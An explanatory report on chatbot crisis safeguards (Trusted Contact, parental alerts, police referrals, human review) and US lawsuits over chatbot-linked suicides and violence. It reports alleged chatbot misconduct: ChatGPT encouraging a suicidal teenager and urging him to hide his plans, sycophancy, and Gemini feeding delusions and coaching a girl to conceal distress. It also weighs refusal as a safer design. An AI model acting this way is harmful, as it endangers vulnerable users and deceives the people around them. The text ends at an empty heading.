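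In September 2025, OpenAI began moving some sensitive conversations to a model that reasons longer before it replies. Some users objected to losing the model they had chosen. The benefit is uncertain, since extra reasoning did not reliably improve scores on K-Bench. A switch makes most sense when the user is talking to an older, more sycophantic model.

ChatGPT also suggests breaks during long sessions. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), relaying a Reuters story on OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use, says that nearly half of the teenagers who saw a break reminder paused or ended the chat within five minutes. But teenagers averaged less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, so many of them might have stopped anyway. To measure the reminder's effect, OpenAI would have to withhold it from a random group. The people who most need a break are probably the small group, under 2 per cent, who use ChatGPT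 for over three hours at a stretch, and the overall figure doesn't show whether they stopped.

Ending a conversation outright is riskier, because a person who has just admitted to wanting to die could take a closed chat as proof that nobody will listen. In August 2025 Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, but told them not to use it if the user might be about to harm themselves or someone else. Mathias Habib's family, however, complains that ChatGPT let the conversation continue. A chatbot could address both concerns by refusing to discuss the dangerous material while staying available and pointing the user to help.

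### Trusted contacts

OpenAI launched Trusted Contact on 7 May 2026. An adult user names one other adult in the settings, for example his sister, who has a week to accept the invitation. If the user later writes about harming himself and the software rates this as a serious concern, ChatGPT tells him that OpenAI may notify his sister and suggests ways to start a conversation with her. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case. If they agree that it is serious, his sister gets a short email, text message or app notification that contains nothing he wrote. It says that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asks her to check on him.

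The early notice gives the user a chance to call his contact himself. It may also lead him to take back what he wrote or to remove her as a contact, which he can do at any time.

OpenAI tries to review each case in under an hour, but it doesn't say in its announcement how often it succeeds. An hour could be too long for someone who is about to act, so the chatbot still has to offer a helpline or emergency number immediately.

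Trusted Contact protects only people who have set it up. heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* reports that the feature is available in most countries, but only on personal accounts. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer opened a new account and saw no mention of it. When she asked about the feature in voice mode, ChatGPT first suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact did not yet work in voice mode and that adoption had been good, but gave no numbers.

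Suicide prevention specialists gave NPR mixed opinions of the feature. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University said that OpenAI should ideally offer it to everyone before an emergency. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, had held focus groups with people who had experience of suicidal thoughts or attempts. They wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, pointed out that seriously suicidal people often believe they are a burden on others. Those who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may be reluctant to name a contact, so the feature may miss some of the most isolated users.

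Trusted Contact also covers only self-harm. Allan Brooks was excited about his supposed discoveries, so the feature would probably not have alerted anyone even if he had named his brother. Extending it to delusions would be difficult because the classifier would make more mistakes, and a paranoid user may have come to suspect the person he named.

### Alerts to parents

Since September 2025, parents who link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's have been able to receive safety alerts. Fortune (2026) reports that both have to opt in, so a teenager who wants to hide suicidal thoughts can decline. OpenAI has since announced alerts about eating disorders. *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026) describes further alerts about teenagers who break the company's rules on violence.

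The Youth AI Safety Institute tested the alerts on more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to parent accounts. Testers wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating and got no alerts, even after an hour, according to Fowler. Alerts came only on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects. If alerts depend on that history, a teenager could tell ChatGPT about a suicide plan for the first time without a parent being alerted. The overall count in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) isn't a failure rate, because a conversation contains many prompts and may need only one alert.

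OpenAI objects that a link between two accounts takes several hours to become active and that most of the tests may have ended before then. Siegel replied that several accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no alerts. According to 凤凰网, Common Sense Media accepts that other accounts had not been linked for long enough. OpenAI's objection therefore weakens the test but doesn't explain all of the results. Repeating the test on accounts linked for two days would largely settle whether the delay explains the missing alerts.

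The delay is a weakness because a parent may link the accounts on the same evening they become worried. The Institute's independence is also open to question. It takes money from industry, including companies whose products it evaluates, though it says it is solely responsible for its results.

An alert can also do harm. It may put a teenager with a violent parent in more danger, and a teenager who has told only ChatGPT that he is gay may fear that his parents will find out. OpenAI says it limits what it shares in alerts about eating disorders. This protects the teenager's privacy but leaves the parent to guess how serious the problem is.

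Some companies give parents a summary of their child's use. In March 2025 Character.AI introduced a weekly email showing how long a teenager had spent on the service and with which characters. Meta said in October 2025 that it would let parents block its AI characters and see what topics their teenagers discussed with them. Such summaries may reveal an unhealthy habit, but a weekly email is too slow to help in a crisis.

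### Emergency services

In August 2025 OpenAI said that, to respect users' privacy, it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. It has a different policy on threats to others. A month later it said it would try to contact the parents of a suicidal user under 18, or the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent.

A company often doesn't know where a user is. An account may contain only an email address, and the user's internet connection may reveal only a city. If the police find the right address, they usually carry out a welfare check, a visit to see whether the person is safe. They may arrive in time to get the person to hospital, but they may also terrify someone who has a delusion that the government is watching them, and US police have killed people during welfare checks.

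It is hard to measure whether police visits save lives, because police tend to visit the people who seem to be in most danger. Many of those people could later die even if the visits did no harm, and few might die even if the visits made no difference, since most people with suicidal thoughts never act on them. Researchers could learn more by comparing areas where police respond with similar areas where mental health workers respond to the same kind of call.

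### An ambiguous message at 2 a.m.

Suppose a woman using a chatbot for help with her tax return writes at 2 a.m., "I can't do this any more. I just want it to stop." She could be frustrated with the paperwork or thinking about suicide.

A chatbot may be unable to tell whether a user working on her tax return is suicidal or only frustrated with the paperwork. If she is suicidal and the chatbot offers to simplify the next form, it has missed what may be the only hint she gives anyone that night. If she is only frustrated and police come to her door at 3 a.m., she will be frightened and embarrassed, and the officers will be unavailable to someone who needs them. She may also never confide in a chatbot again, even when she is in real trouble.

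Once a risk is detected, the best response is to ask the user directly whether they are thinking about suicide. Clinicians ask the same question, and research has generally found that asking does not make people more suicidal.

To see how much the question helps, suppose 1,000 adults send a message like hers and 20 of them are in immediate danger (all numbers here are invented). When the chatbot asks, 14 of the 20 say yes. Six of the other 980 also say yes. These six have had passing thoughts of suicide but are in no immediate danger.

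| Response | People in danger identified | People in danger missed | Others affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on with the tax return | 0 | 20 | None |
| Ask, then alert a trusted contact if the answer is yes | 14 | 6 | 6 unnecessary alerts |
| Send the police to everyone | 20 | 0 | 980 unnecessary visits |

The question takes the other 974 people a few seconds to answer. The chatbot can show a helpline number alongside it, so that the six people who are in danger but deny it still see one. If the woman says yes, the chatbot should ask whether she has a plan and whether she is safe right now, because her answers determine whether a message to her sister is enough.

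### Privacy and human review

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports that, in addition to the staff who review crises, OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. Part of their job is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less likely to present itself as human. Their work reduces users' privacy, but it may help prevent some of the harms in the cases above.

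The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI uses software to remove personal information before they read the conversations. But the software can miss unusual identifiers (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). Contractors can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes suggests where the person lives.

Other companies use human reviewers too. Anthropic says it does this only for users who have turned the setting on, and Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026) found that contractors review what users send to Microsoft's Copilot.

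In September 2026 two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, seeking to sue on behalf of many other users. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports their allegation that OpenAI misled them about privacy, because outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. The news site 404 Media had asked OpenAI where it told users about human review. OpenAI answered only after the site published its story, pointing to a help page. The case may depend partly on whether such pages told users enough for them to have consented.

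Users who hear about the lawsuit may not distinguish the contractors from the small team that handles crises, and may stop mentioning suicide altogether. In a survey of 300 US ChatGPT users by Tran, Lu and colleagues, 82 per cent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, yet nearly half said they had discussed health topics. So people confide in chatbots despite some concern about privacy. But someone who works with the conversations told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor reading them, so the survey can't show how much people would hold back if they knew.

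Lawsuits, as well as reviewers, could expose users' conversations. In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a lawsuit could force the company to hand over users' most sensitive conversations, and called this "very screwed up" (Smith, 2025, *OpenAI is reading your conversations with ChatGPT*).

A company could reduce the harm to trust by explaining crisis review in a sentence that users see when they first open the app. Some users would then confide less. Without the explanation, they might confide more at first, then feel betrayed when a relative gets an alert.

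### The follow-up a clinician would provide

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide. She had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but had not told her therapist, parents or best friend.

A therapist who learns that a patient is suicidal has a professional duty to assess the danger and follow up. That could mean writing a safety plan with her, seeing her again within days and phoning if she misses the appointment. A chatbot usually waits for the next message. If the user stops writing, it cannot tell whether she has fallen asleep, feels better or has died.

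Some evidence suggests that follow-up helps. Madelyn Gould and colleagues (2018) interviewed 550 people who had called US crisis lines and whom counsellors had later phoned back. About 80 per cent said the follow-up had stopped them from killing themselves. The study had no comparison group, and people who found the calls useless may have been less willing to take part, so the true effect is probably smaller.

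A chatbot could message a user the next morning to ask how she is. To do that, the company would have to store a record that she had been suicidal, and the message might appear on a phone that her children also use. Someone would need to act if she didn't reply. An adult could name a therapist as their trusted contact, but the therapist would have to agree to receive alerts at any hour.

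## Claims that companies owe users a duty of care

Families want US courts to decide whether chatbot companies have legal duties towards their users similar to those a therapist has towards a suicidal patient. They argue that a company owes users a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm them. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have held a trial on this question or on whether a chatbot caused anyone's death. Rulings so far have settled only which claims can go ahead and where.

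### The claims in Adam Raine's case

Adam Raine's parents make seven claims against OpenAI in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, dated 22 October 2025. Six also name Sam Altman as a defendant. OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November. The table lists the main claims and puts each of OpenAI's points beside the claim it affects most.

| Claim | What the parents must prove | What they allege | OpenAI's answer |
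|---|---|---|---|
| Design defect | The design was unreasonably dangerous and was a substantial factor in the death | ChatGPT encouraged a suicidal boy and kept him talking | It directed him to seek help more than 100 times |
| Failure to warn | OpenAI gave no adequate warning of a danger it knew or could have known about, and a warning would have helped | They would have stopped or monitored his use | Its terms required parental consent for under-18s and banned use for self-harm |
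| Negligence | OpenAI had a duty of care and broke it, and this was a substantial factor in the death | It rushed safety tests and weakened its rules on suicide | He had serious risk factors years before he used ChatGPT |
| Wrongful death | OpenAI's wrongful act caused the death and their own losses | They lost his love, company and support | ChatGPT did not cause his death |
| Unfair competition, based partly on the crime of aiding suicide | OpenAI's business practices were unlawful, unfair or deceptive | A person who wrote what ChatGPT wrote would face prosecution | Any cause was his own misuse |

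Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's points about the 100 directions, the risk factors and the cause of death. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* quotes the same court filing on misuse and the terms of use.

A design defect is a flaw in a product's design that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. Liability for design defects is strict, so the parents don't have to prove that OpenAI was careless. In California, they can prove a defect by showing either that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits.

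The parents allege that OpenAI had already used a safer design, under which early versions of ChatGPT refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI instead told its models to help users "feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of "disallowed content". ChatGPT still firmly refused requests that would infringe copyright, so the parents argue that OpenAI could have kept the same kind of refusal for suicide.

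The lawyers for Adam's parents say in one passage that the refusal rule ended in May 2024 and in another that it ended in February 2025. The parents link the February change to a rise in Adam's use, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. If the rule ended in May 2024, before he became a regular user that September, its removal can't explain the rise. The February change still could, and so could his worsening distress.

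A jury might not consider a chatbot's refusal safer, since it can leave a suicidal person alone. The parents want a court to require chatbots to automatically end conversations with suicidal people and report them to parents.

OpenAI can cite the 100 times ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help as evidence that its safeguards often worked and that he did not act on them. But those directions also make it harder for OpenAI to argue that nobody could have detected the danger. The parents allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm and assigned more than 90 per cent confidence to 23 of them. A jury would need to see what ChatGPT wrote after each direction, because a helpline number does little good if the next reply encourages secrecy.

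The failure-to-warn claims concern emotional dependence and safeguards that can weaken during long conversations. Under strict liability, OpenAI had to warn of dangers that were known or knowable when it released the product. Under negligence, it had to give the warnings a reasonable company would have given. Adam's parents say they would have acted on a warning, but one that appeared only in the app might have reached only Adam. They would have a stronger case if OpenAI could easily have sent a warning to parents.

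To support their negligence claim, the parents allege that Altman overruled safety staff and cut months of testing to launch GPT-4o sooner. If they also prove conscious disregard for users' safety, a jury could award punitive damages. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts don't defeat the negligence claim, because a careless defendant is generally responsible even when the person harmed was already vulnerable. But they do help OpenAI argue that he might have died anyway.

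The wrongful-death claim covers the parents' own losses. A separate survival claim covers what Adam could have sued for had he lived, including his distress before he died. Both depend on proving one of the other claims.

In California, anyone who "deliberately aids, advises, or encourages another to commit suicide" commits a felony. Adam's parents cite this law in their unfair-competition claim, which could win them a refund of his subscription and a court order to change ChatGPT, but not damages for his death. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* lists four other suits in which plaintiffs use the same law to argue negligence per se. Under that rule, a plaintiff can establish carelessness by showing that the defendant broke a law meant to prevent this kind of harm.

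The word "deliberately" is a problem for all five families. The law does not treat software as having intentions, so the families would probably have to show that people at OpenAI meant to aid or encourage suicide, which is much more than deciding to keep users talking.

OpenAI blames Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. His family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called this response "disturbing" in a statement quoted by PC Gamer. Edelson said OpenAI was trying to "find fault in everyone else", even arguing that Adam had broken its terms.

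Misuse is a weak defence if the company could have foreseen it. OpenAI ran software to detect messages about self-harm, so it expected some users to write them. The defence may still reduce the damages OpenAI has to pay, because a California jury can divide responsibility between the two sides.

In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says that the original complaint quoted Adam's chats selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them. In December 2025 it added that his family wanted to keep only part of them sealed.

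### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most detailed ruling on these claims came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. On 21 May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims against Character.AI and Google proceed, including wrongful death, product liability and negligence. She dismissed the claim that the companies intentionally inflicted emotional distress (Bloomberg Law, *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*, 2025).

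Conway ruled that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because releasing the app had "created a foreseeable risk of harm" that the companies could control. She let the failure-to-warn claim proceed because Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known the dangers. Conway took the allegations as true at this early stage, so she made no finding that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death.

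Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* notes that a negligence per se claim also survived. That claim relied on a Florida law about simulated sex with minors online, so the ruling is little help to families who rely on California's law against aiding suicide.

Conway accepted that Character.AI could invoke its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold that the Character A.I. LLM's output is speech" at that stage, which left the question open for later in the case. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), by Garcia's lawyers, overstates the ruling by saying that the outputs "are not protected speech".

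Character.AI and the other defendants wanted to appeal at once. FIRE, a free-speech group, supported them in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), arguing that an appeals court should settle the constitutional question before the case went further. Conway refused permission in July 2025.

*New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) reports that the parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026 on largely undisclosed terms. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies settled several families' lawsuits that month and that the filings contained no admission of liability. No appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling. Other judges may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it.

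### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict liability applies to products, not services. Character.AI argued that it provided a service and that product liability law does not cover ideas. OpenAI likewise calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its California filings, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

Conway treated Character.AI as a product only for claims about defects in the app, such as missing age checks, not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. Earlier courts had reached different conclusions about whether software was a product. In 2002 a federal court ruled that the video game Mortal Kombat was not a product in a suit claiming that it had inspired a stabbing. In 2022 a Florida court treated the Lyft app as a product in a suit by someone hit by a Lyft driver.

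Goldman calls Conway's distinction "illusory" because nobody can discuss a flaw in such an app without discussing what the app produces. This is a good objection to claims about sycophancy, which consists entirely of words. It is weaker against claims about features such as parental alerts, which a company could add without changing the chatbot's replies.

California judges have also reached different conclusions. In 2023 a state court found Facebook more like a service than a product, while a federal court examined the features of several social media platforms one by one. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes the federal court's approach and notes that companies may have to disclose internal design decisions and test results even if they win.

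Plaintiffs usually also need to describe a better design, which is difficult when developers can't fully explain why a model writes what it does. Proposing a rule that ends or escalates a conversation avoids some of this problem, since a company can build one without understanding how the model works. If a court decides that ChatGPT is a service, families can still sue for negligence, but they will have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

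### Whether chatbot replies are protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to punish speech, including through damages in a civil lawsuit. Character.AI compared Garcia's suit with failed suits over music, films and video games that people had blamed for suicides and other harm.

Eugene Volokh of Stanford's Hoover Institution similarly argues in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) that a jury should not decide whether it was reasonable for *Romeo and Juliet* to portray teenage suicide romantically. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, warns that if chatbot output had no protection, the government could restrict which political views chatbots express.

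Matthew Bergman, who represents several of the families, replies that a chatbot's output is only "statistical correlation" and does not communicate a person's thoughts. Branum's warning shows the danger of that argument, which would leave a chatbot's answers about an election as unprotected as its answers about suicide. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticises Conway for doubting that the output is speech.

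Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, has a better argument for the families. Even if chatbot output is speech, some speech is unprotected, and some states make it a crime to tell someone to kill themselves. Unlike *Romeo and Juliet*, a chatbot can respond to an individual user who has just written that he is suicidal. A court could therefore protect chatbot output in general and still allow a claim over replies that encouraged a particular boy to die.

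How much speech is restricted also depends on the remedy. An order never to discuss suicide would keep useful information from many adults, while an order to tell parents about a child in danger would restrict much less. Goldman argues that the First Amendment rules out mandatory age checks online, but in June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornography sites.

### Section 230

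Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from liability for content that other people provide, so someone defamed in a Facebook post usually has to sue the person who wrote it. In September 2026 a judge relied on Section 230 to dismiss a suit against Google over fraudulent apps in its store, though the plaintiffs may amend their claims, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*.

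A chatbot company could argue that its model only rearranges text from its training data and the user's own messages. Some courts have protected algorithms that choose which posts people see. In July 2025, a New York appeals court ruled that Meta's recommendations were protected editorial decisions. But a federal appeals court allowed some claims over TikTok's recommendations in 2024.

Section 230 looks like the weakest of the main defences. Chatbots are harder to defend under it than recommendation systems, because they compose new sentences and Section 230 doesn't protect a company from liability for content it helped to create. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) finds that the early chatbot cases have mostly relied on product and negligence law without involving Section 230.

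### Duty, and suicide as the user's own act

In US law, people generally have no duty to rescue a stranger. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court ruled that church counsellors had no duty to refer a suicidal young man to a professional. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot company has an even weaker relationship with its users, since nobody at the company is counselling them.

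The families can answer that their complaint is about more than a failure to rescue. People generally have to take care that their own conduct doesn't endanger others, and the Raines allege that ChatGPT's replies made Adam's danger worse. On this reasoning, a duty is easier to establish for replies that encouraged him than for the failure to tell his parents. OpenAI has also argued that it had no duty to warn anyone before a shooting at Florida State University, but that case concerns danger to people other than the user.

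US courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own decision, which breaks the legal connection between an earlier careless act and the death. They make exceptions, for example when the defendant had a duty to guard against suicide, or caused a mental state in which the person could not control the impulse. The result often depends on how foreseeable the suicide was to the defendant.

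OpenAI could argue that Adam's months of discussing suicide show a settled decision. But he was 16, and OpenAI's systems were screening for suicide risk, which weakens this defence. It would also be weaker if a user had died while deluded, because someone who has lost touch with reality may not be choosing freely.

### The coordinated California lawsuits

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated 12 lawsuits as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. Coordination puts one judge in charge of shared questions, so an OpenAI engineer doesn't have to give the same evidence 12 times, but each family still has to prove its own case.

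OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and the executor of Suzanne Adams's estate opposed it. The order paused all the cases until a judge was assigned to manage them. The Raines' suit was the oldest, so they probably had the most to lose from a delay.

By August Judge Ethan Schulman was in charge of the coordinated ChatGPT product liability cases. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that he appointed four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee. He warned that he would restructure the team if its members failed to cooperate. Microsoft is also a defendant.

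There appears to have been no ruling on duty, defect or causation, and no trial date set, by early December 2026. New cases keep arriving, and Bernard and Hendrix report that Tech Justice Law expects the four it filed in October to join.

The eight suits in the original petition concern GPT-4o, so much of the evidence about its design will apply to all of them. The petitioners expected to question at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. Suits over later models will need some different evidence, since a flaw in GPT-4o doesn't prove that GPT-5 had it.

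A related case is in federal court. Emily Lyons, who administers Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate, sued OpenAI in December 2025 over his killing of his mother and his suicide. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the suit because his mother's estate was already suing in state court.

Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let a federal case against OpenAI continue alongside a state case. He doubted that the state case would resolve the federal one. Whether ChatGPT led Soelberg to kill his mother by encouraging delusions is a different question from whether it led him to kill himself, and OpenAI might have known about one risk but not the other. Seeborg's five-page ruling does not decide whether OpenAI had a duty to Soelberg or caused either death.

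### Lawsuits over Gemini

Google faces similar claims over its chatbot, Gemini. O'Brien (2026) reports that Joel Gavalas sued the company in March 2026 over the suicide of his 36-year-old son, Jonathan. The father alleges that Gemini drew Jonathan into a series of delusions and sent him on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport.

A Google spokesperson described the conversations as a long fantasy role play, according to Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit*. That description may help Google if Jonathan knew he was playing, but it would help much less if the logs show that he had come to believe the story and that Gemini's replies kept developing it.

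In May, Google asked the court to dismiss the case. MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026) summarises Google's arguments that words and ideas exchanged with a general-purpose chatbot can't be a product hazard, and that the First Amendment protects more than speakers. No ruling appears to be public. If the judge rules on these points, the decision could be a useful comparison with Garcia, because Gemini is a general assistant and Jonathan was an adult.

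A second suit, filed on 4 November 2026, concerns a 13-year-old girl who used Gemini through Google search on a school laptop. *Emma v. Google* (2026), by her lawyers at EdTech Law Center, says she was exchanging thousands of messages a month by March. They allege that Gemini told her she had several severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress. The case has since moved to federal court in California, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

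### How legal causation differs from scientific causation

Scientists study whether chatbots make suicide or psychosis more common among many users, while a jury has to decide whether a company's conduct was a substantial factor in harming one person. In California, a substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. Conduct generally isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

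The plaintiff has to show that the chatbot more likely than not contributed to the harm. Scientists usually want much stronger evidence before they accept a new cause. A jury could therefore find that ChatGPT contributed to one death while researchers still can't tell whether it has raised the suicide rate.

Statistics alone would rarely be enough to win such a case. Suppose 100 users would have died by suicide without the chatbot, and using it causes some additional deaths.

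| Increase in risk | Deaths that would have happened anyway | Extra deaths | Chance that a given death was an extra one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 200% | 100 | 200 | 67% |

If the only evidence is that a person used a chatbot, its use must more than double the risk of harm for causation to be more likely than not. Evidence about the individual, such as conversations in which the chatbot repeatedly encouraged suicide, can change this.

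Chat logs can show whether the user or the chatbot first raised an idea, and whether the user changed a plan after a reply. The Raines allege that Adam wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and stop him, and that ChatGPT urged him not to leave it. If the full log supports this, the exchange is better evidence of causation than any count of how often either side mentioned suicide, because Adam might have lived if he had left the sign. OpenAI would look for messages showing that he had already made up his mind, or that he ignored what ChatGPT wrote.

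Experts can fill some of the gaps. A psychiatrist could compare the chat log with medical records and interviews with relatives to judge how much danger the person was in before using the chatbot. An engineer could run the same messages through a version with a stricter rule and show how its replies would have differed. Neither can know what the person would have done next, and a judge can exclude an expert whose opinion is mostly speculation.

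It is especially hard to prove that a missing safeguard caused a death, because several things would have had to go right for the safeguard to prevent it. Suppose a jury thinks each of three steps had an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before: an alert reaching Adam's parents in time, his parents then getting him help, and that help saving him. The chance of all three is about 51 per cent, barely enough for the parents to win. If each step had a 75 per cent chance, the combined chance would be 42 per cent and they would lose.

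## Whether companies must warn police or potential victims

Suzanne Adams never used ChatGPT, so a duty that OpenAI owed only to its users would not have covered her. A duty to warn is a legal obligation to alert a potential victim or the authorities to a danger that someone else poses. No US court appears to have decided whether a chatbot company has this duty. Lawsuits over a school shooting in Canada are the main test, and they rely partly on a 50-year-old California case about a psychotherapist.

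### Tarasoff v. Regents

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman when she came back from Brazil. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar so that a hospital could commit him. The officers held Poddar briefly, thought he seemed rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

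In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they know, or by the standards of their profession should know, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The court let the victim's parents pursue their claim against the therapists even though the patient's psychologist had told the police.

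California has since narrowed the rule. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a boy who had threatened to kill a young child in his neighbourhood but had not said which one. He killed a child within a day. The court found no duty to warn, because there was no identifiable target and a general warning would have done little good. Since 1985 a state law has limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient tells them of a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Therapists can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. Some other states allow therapists to warn but don't require it.

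### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed two relatives at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then six people at the local secondary school, and then herself. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that 27 people were injured.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Ann O'Leary, the company's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O’Leary (2026)). Much of what the victims and the province say about the same events remains unproven.

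| Subject | What OpenAI has admitted | What the lawsuits allege |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Its software detected the account in June 2025, and staff reviewed it | The software flagged "gun violence activity and attack planning" |
| Police | It considered a referral but saw no "credible and imminent planning" | Reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), and company leaders overruled them |
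| Second account | She opened one, which OpenAI found only after her name became public | OpenAI let a user it knew to be dangerous return |
| Outcome | It would refer the June 2025 account to police under its newer rules | One phone call could have prevented the shooting |

The allegation that staff recommended a police referral has some support outside the lawsuits. Engadget's *Canadian government demands safety changes from OpenAI* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that some employees had urged the company's leaders to notify the police. The plaintiffs also allege that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, controlled the decision. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026). In that statement, Kwon did not address whether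 the reviewers had recommended a referral.

British Columbia sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. It is the 38th Tumbler Ridge case in that court, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI*, a consultant's briefing (Sharma, 2026). The province wants OpenAI to pay public costs such as policing, health care and a new school.

The claim that one phone call could have prevented the shooting will be hard to prove. Officers who visited in June 2025 might have found no grounds to detain her, just as the campus police let Poddar go. But they would have had eight months to look into her state of mind and access to guns.

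OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, mental health care, gun regulation and schools (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). This argument suggests that OpenAI may also blame those institutions. Moving the cases could also change which law applies. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), Canada's Supreme Court permitted, but did not require, a psychiatrist to warn of a serious and imminent danger to an identifiable person or group.

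OpenAI has since asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that it had no duty to warn, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The company distinguishes itself from a psychotherapist whose patient threatens a "readily identifiable person". It also says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures help OpenAI counter the claim that ChatGPT assisted her, but they are less useful on the duty to warn because 1,800 refusals to one person are also warning signs. The plaintiffs will ask why nobody noticed if many of the refusals came on the second account.

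The conversations could settle some of this, but OpenAI refused to give them to the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the passages in the court papers secret, apart from narrow redactions, but she has not yet ruled on the complete logs. The most important detail for a duty to warn is whether the shooter identified a target. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI's newer rules account for users who don't discuss "the target, means, and timing" of an attack, which suggests that at least one of these was missing from the shooter's conversations.

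### Florida State University and the stalking case

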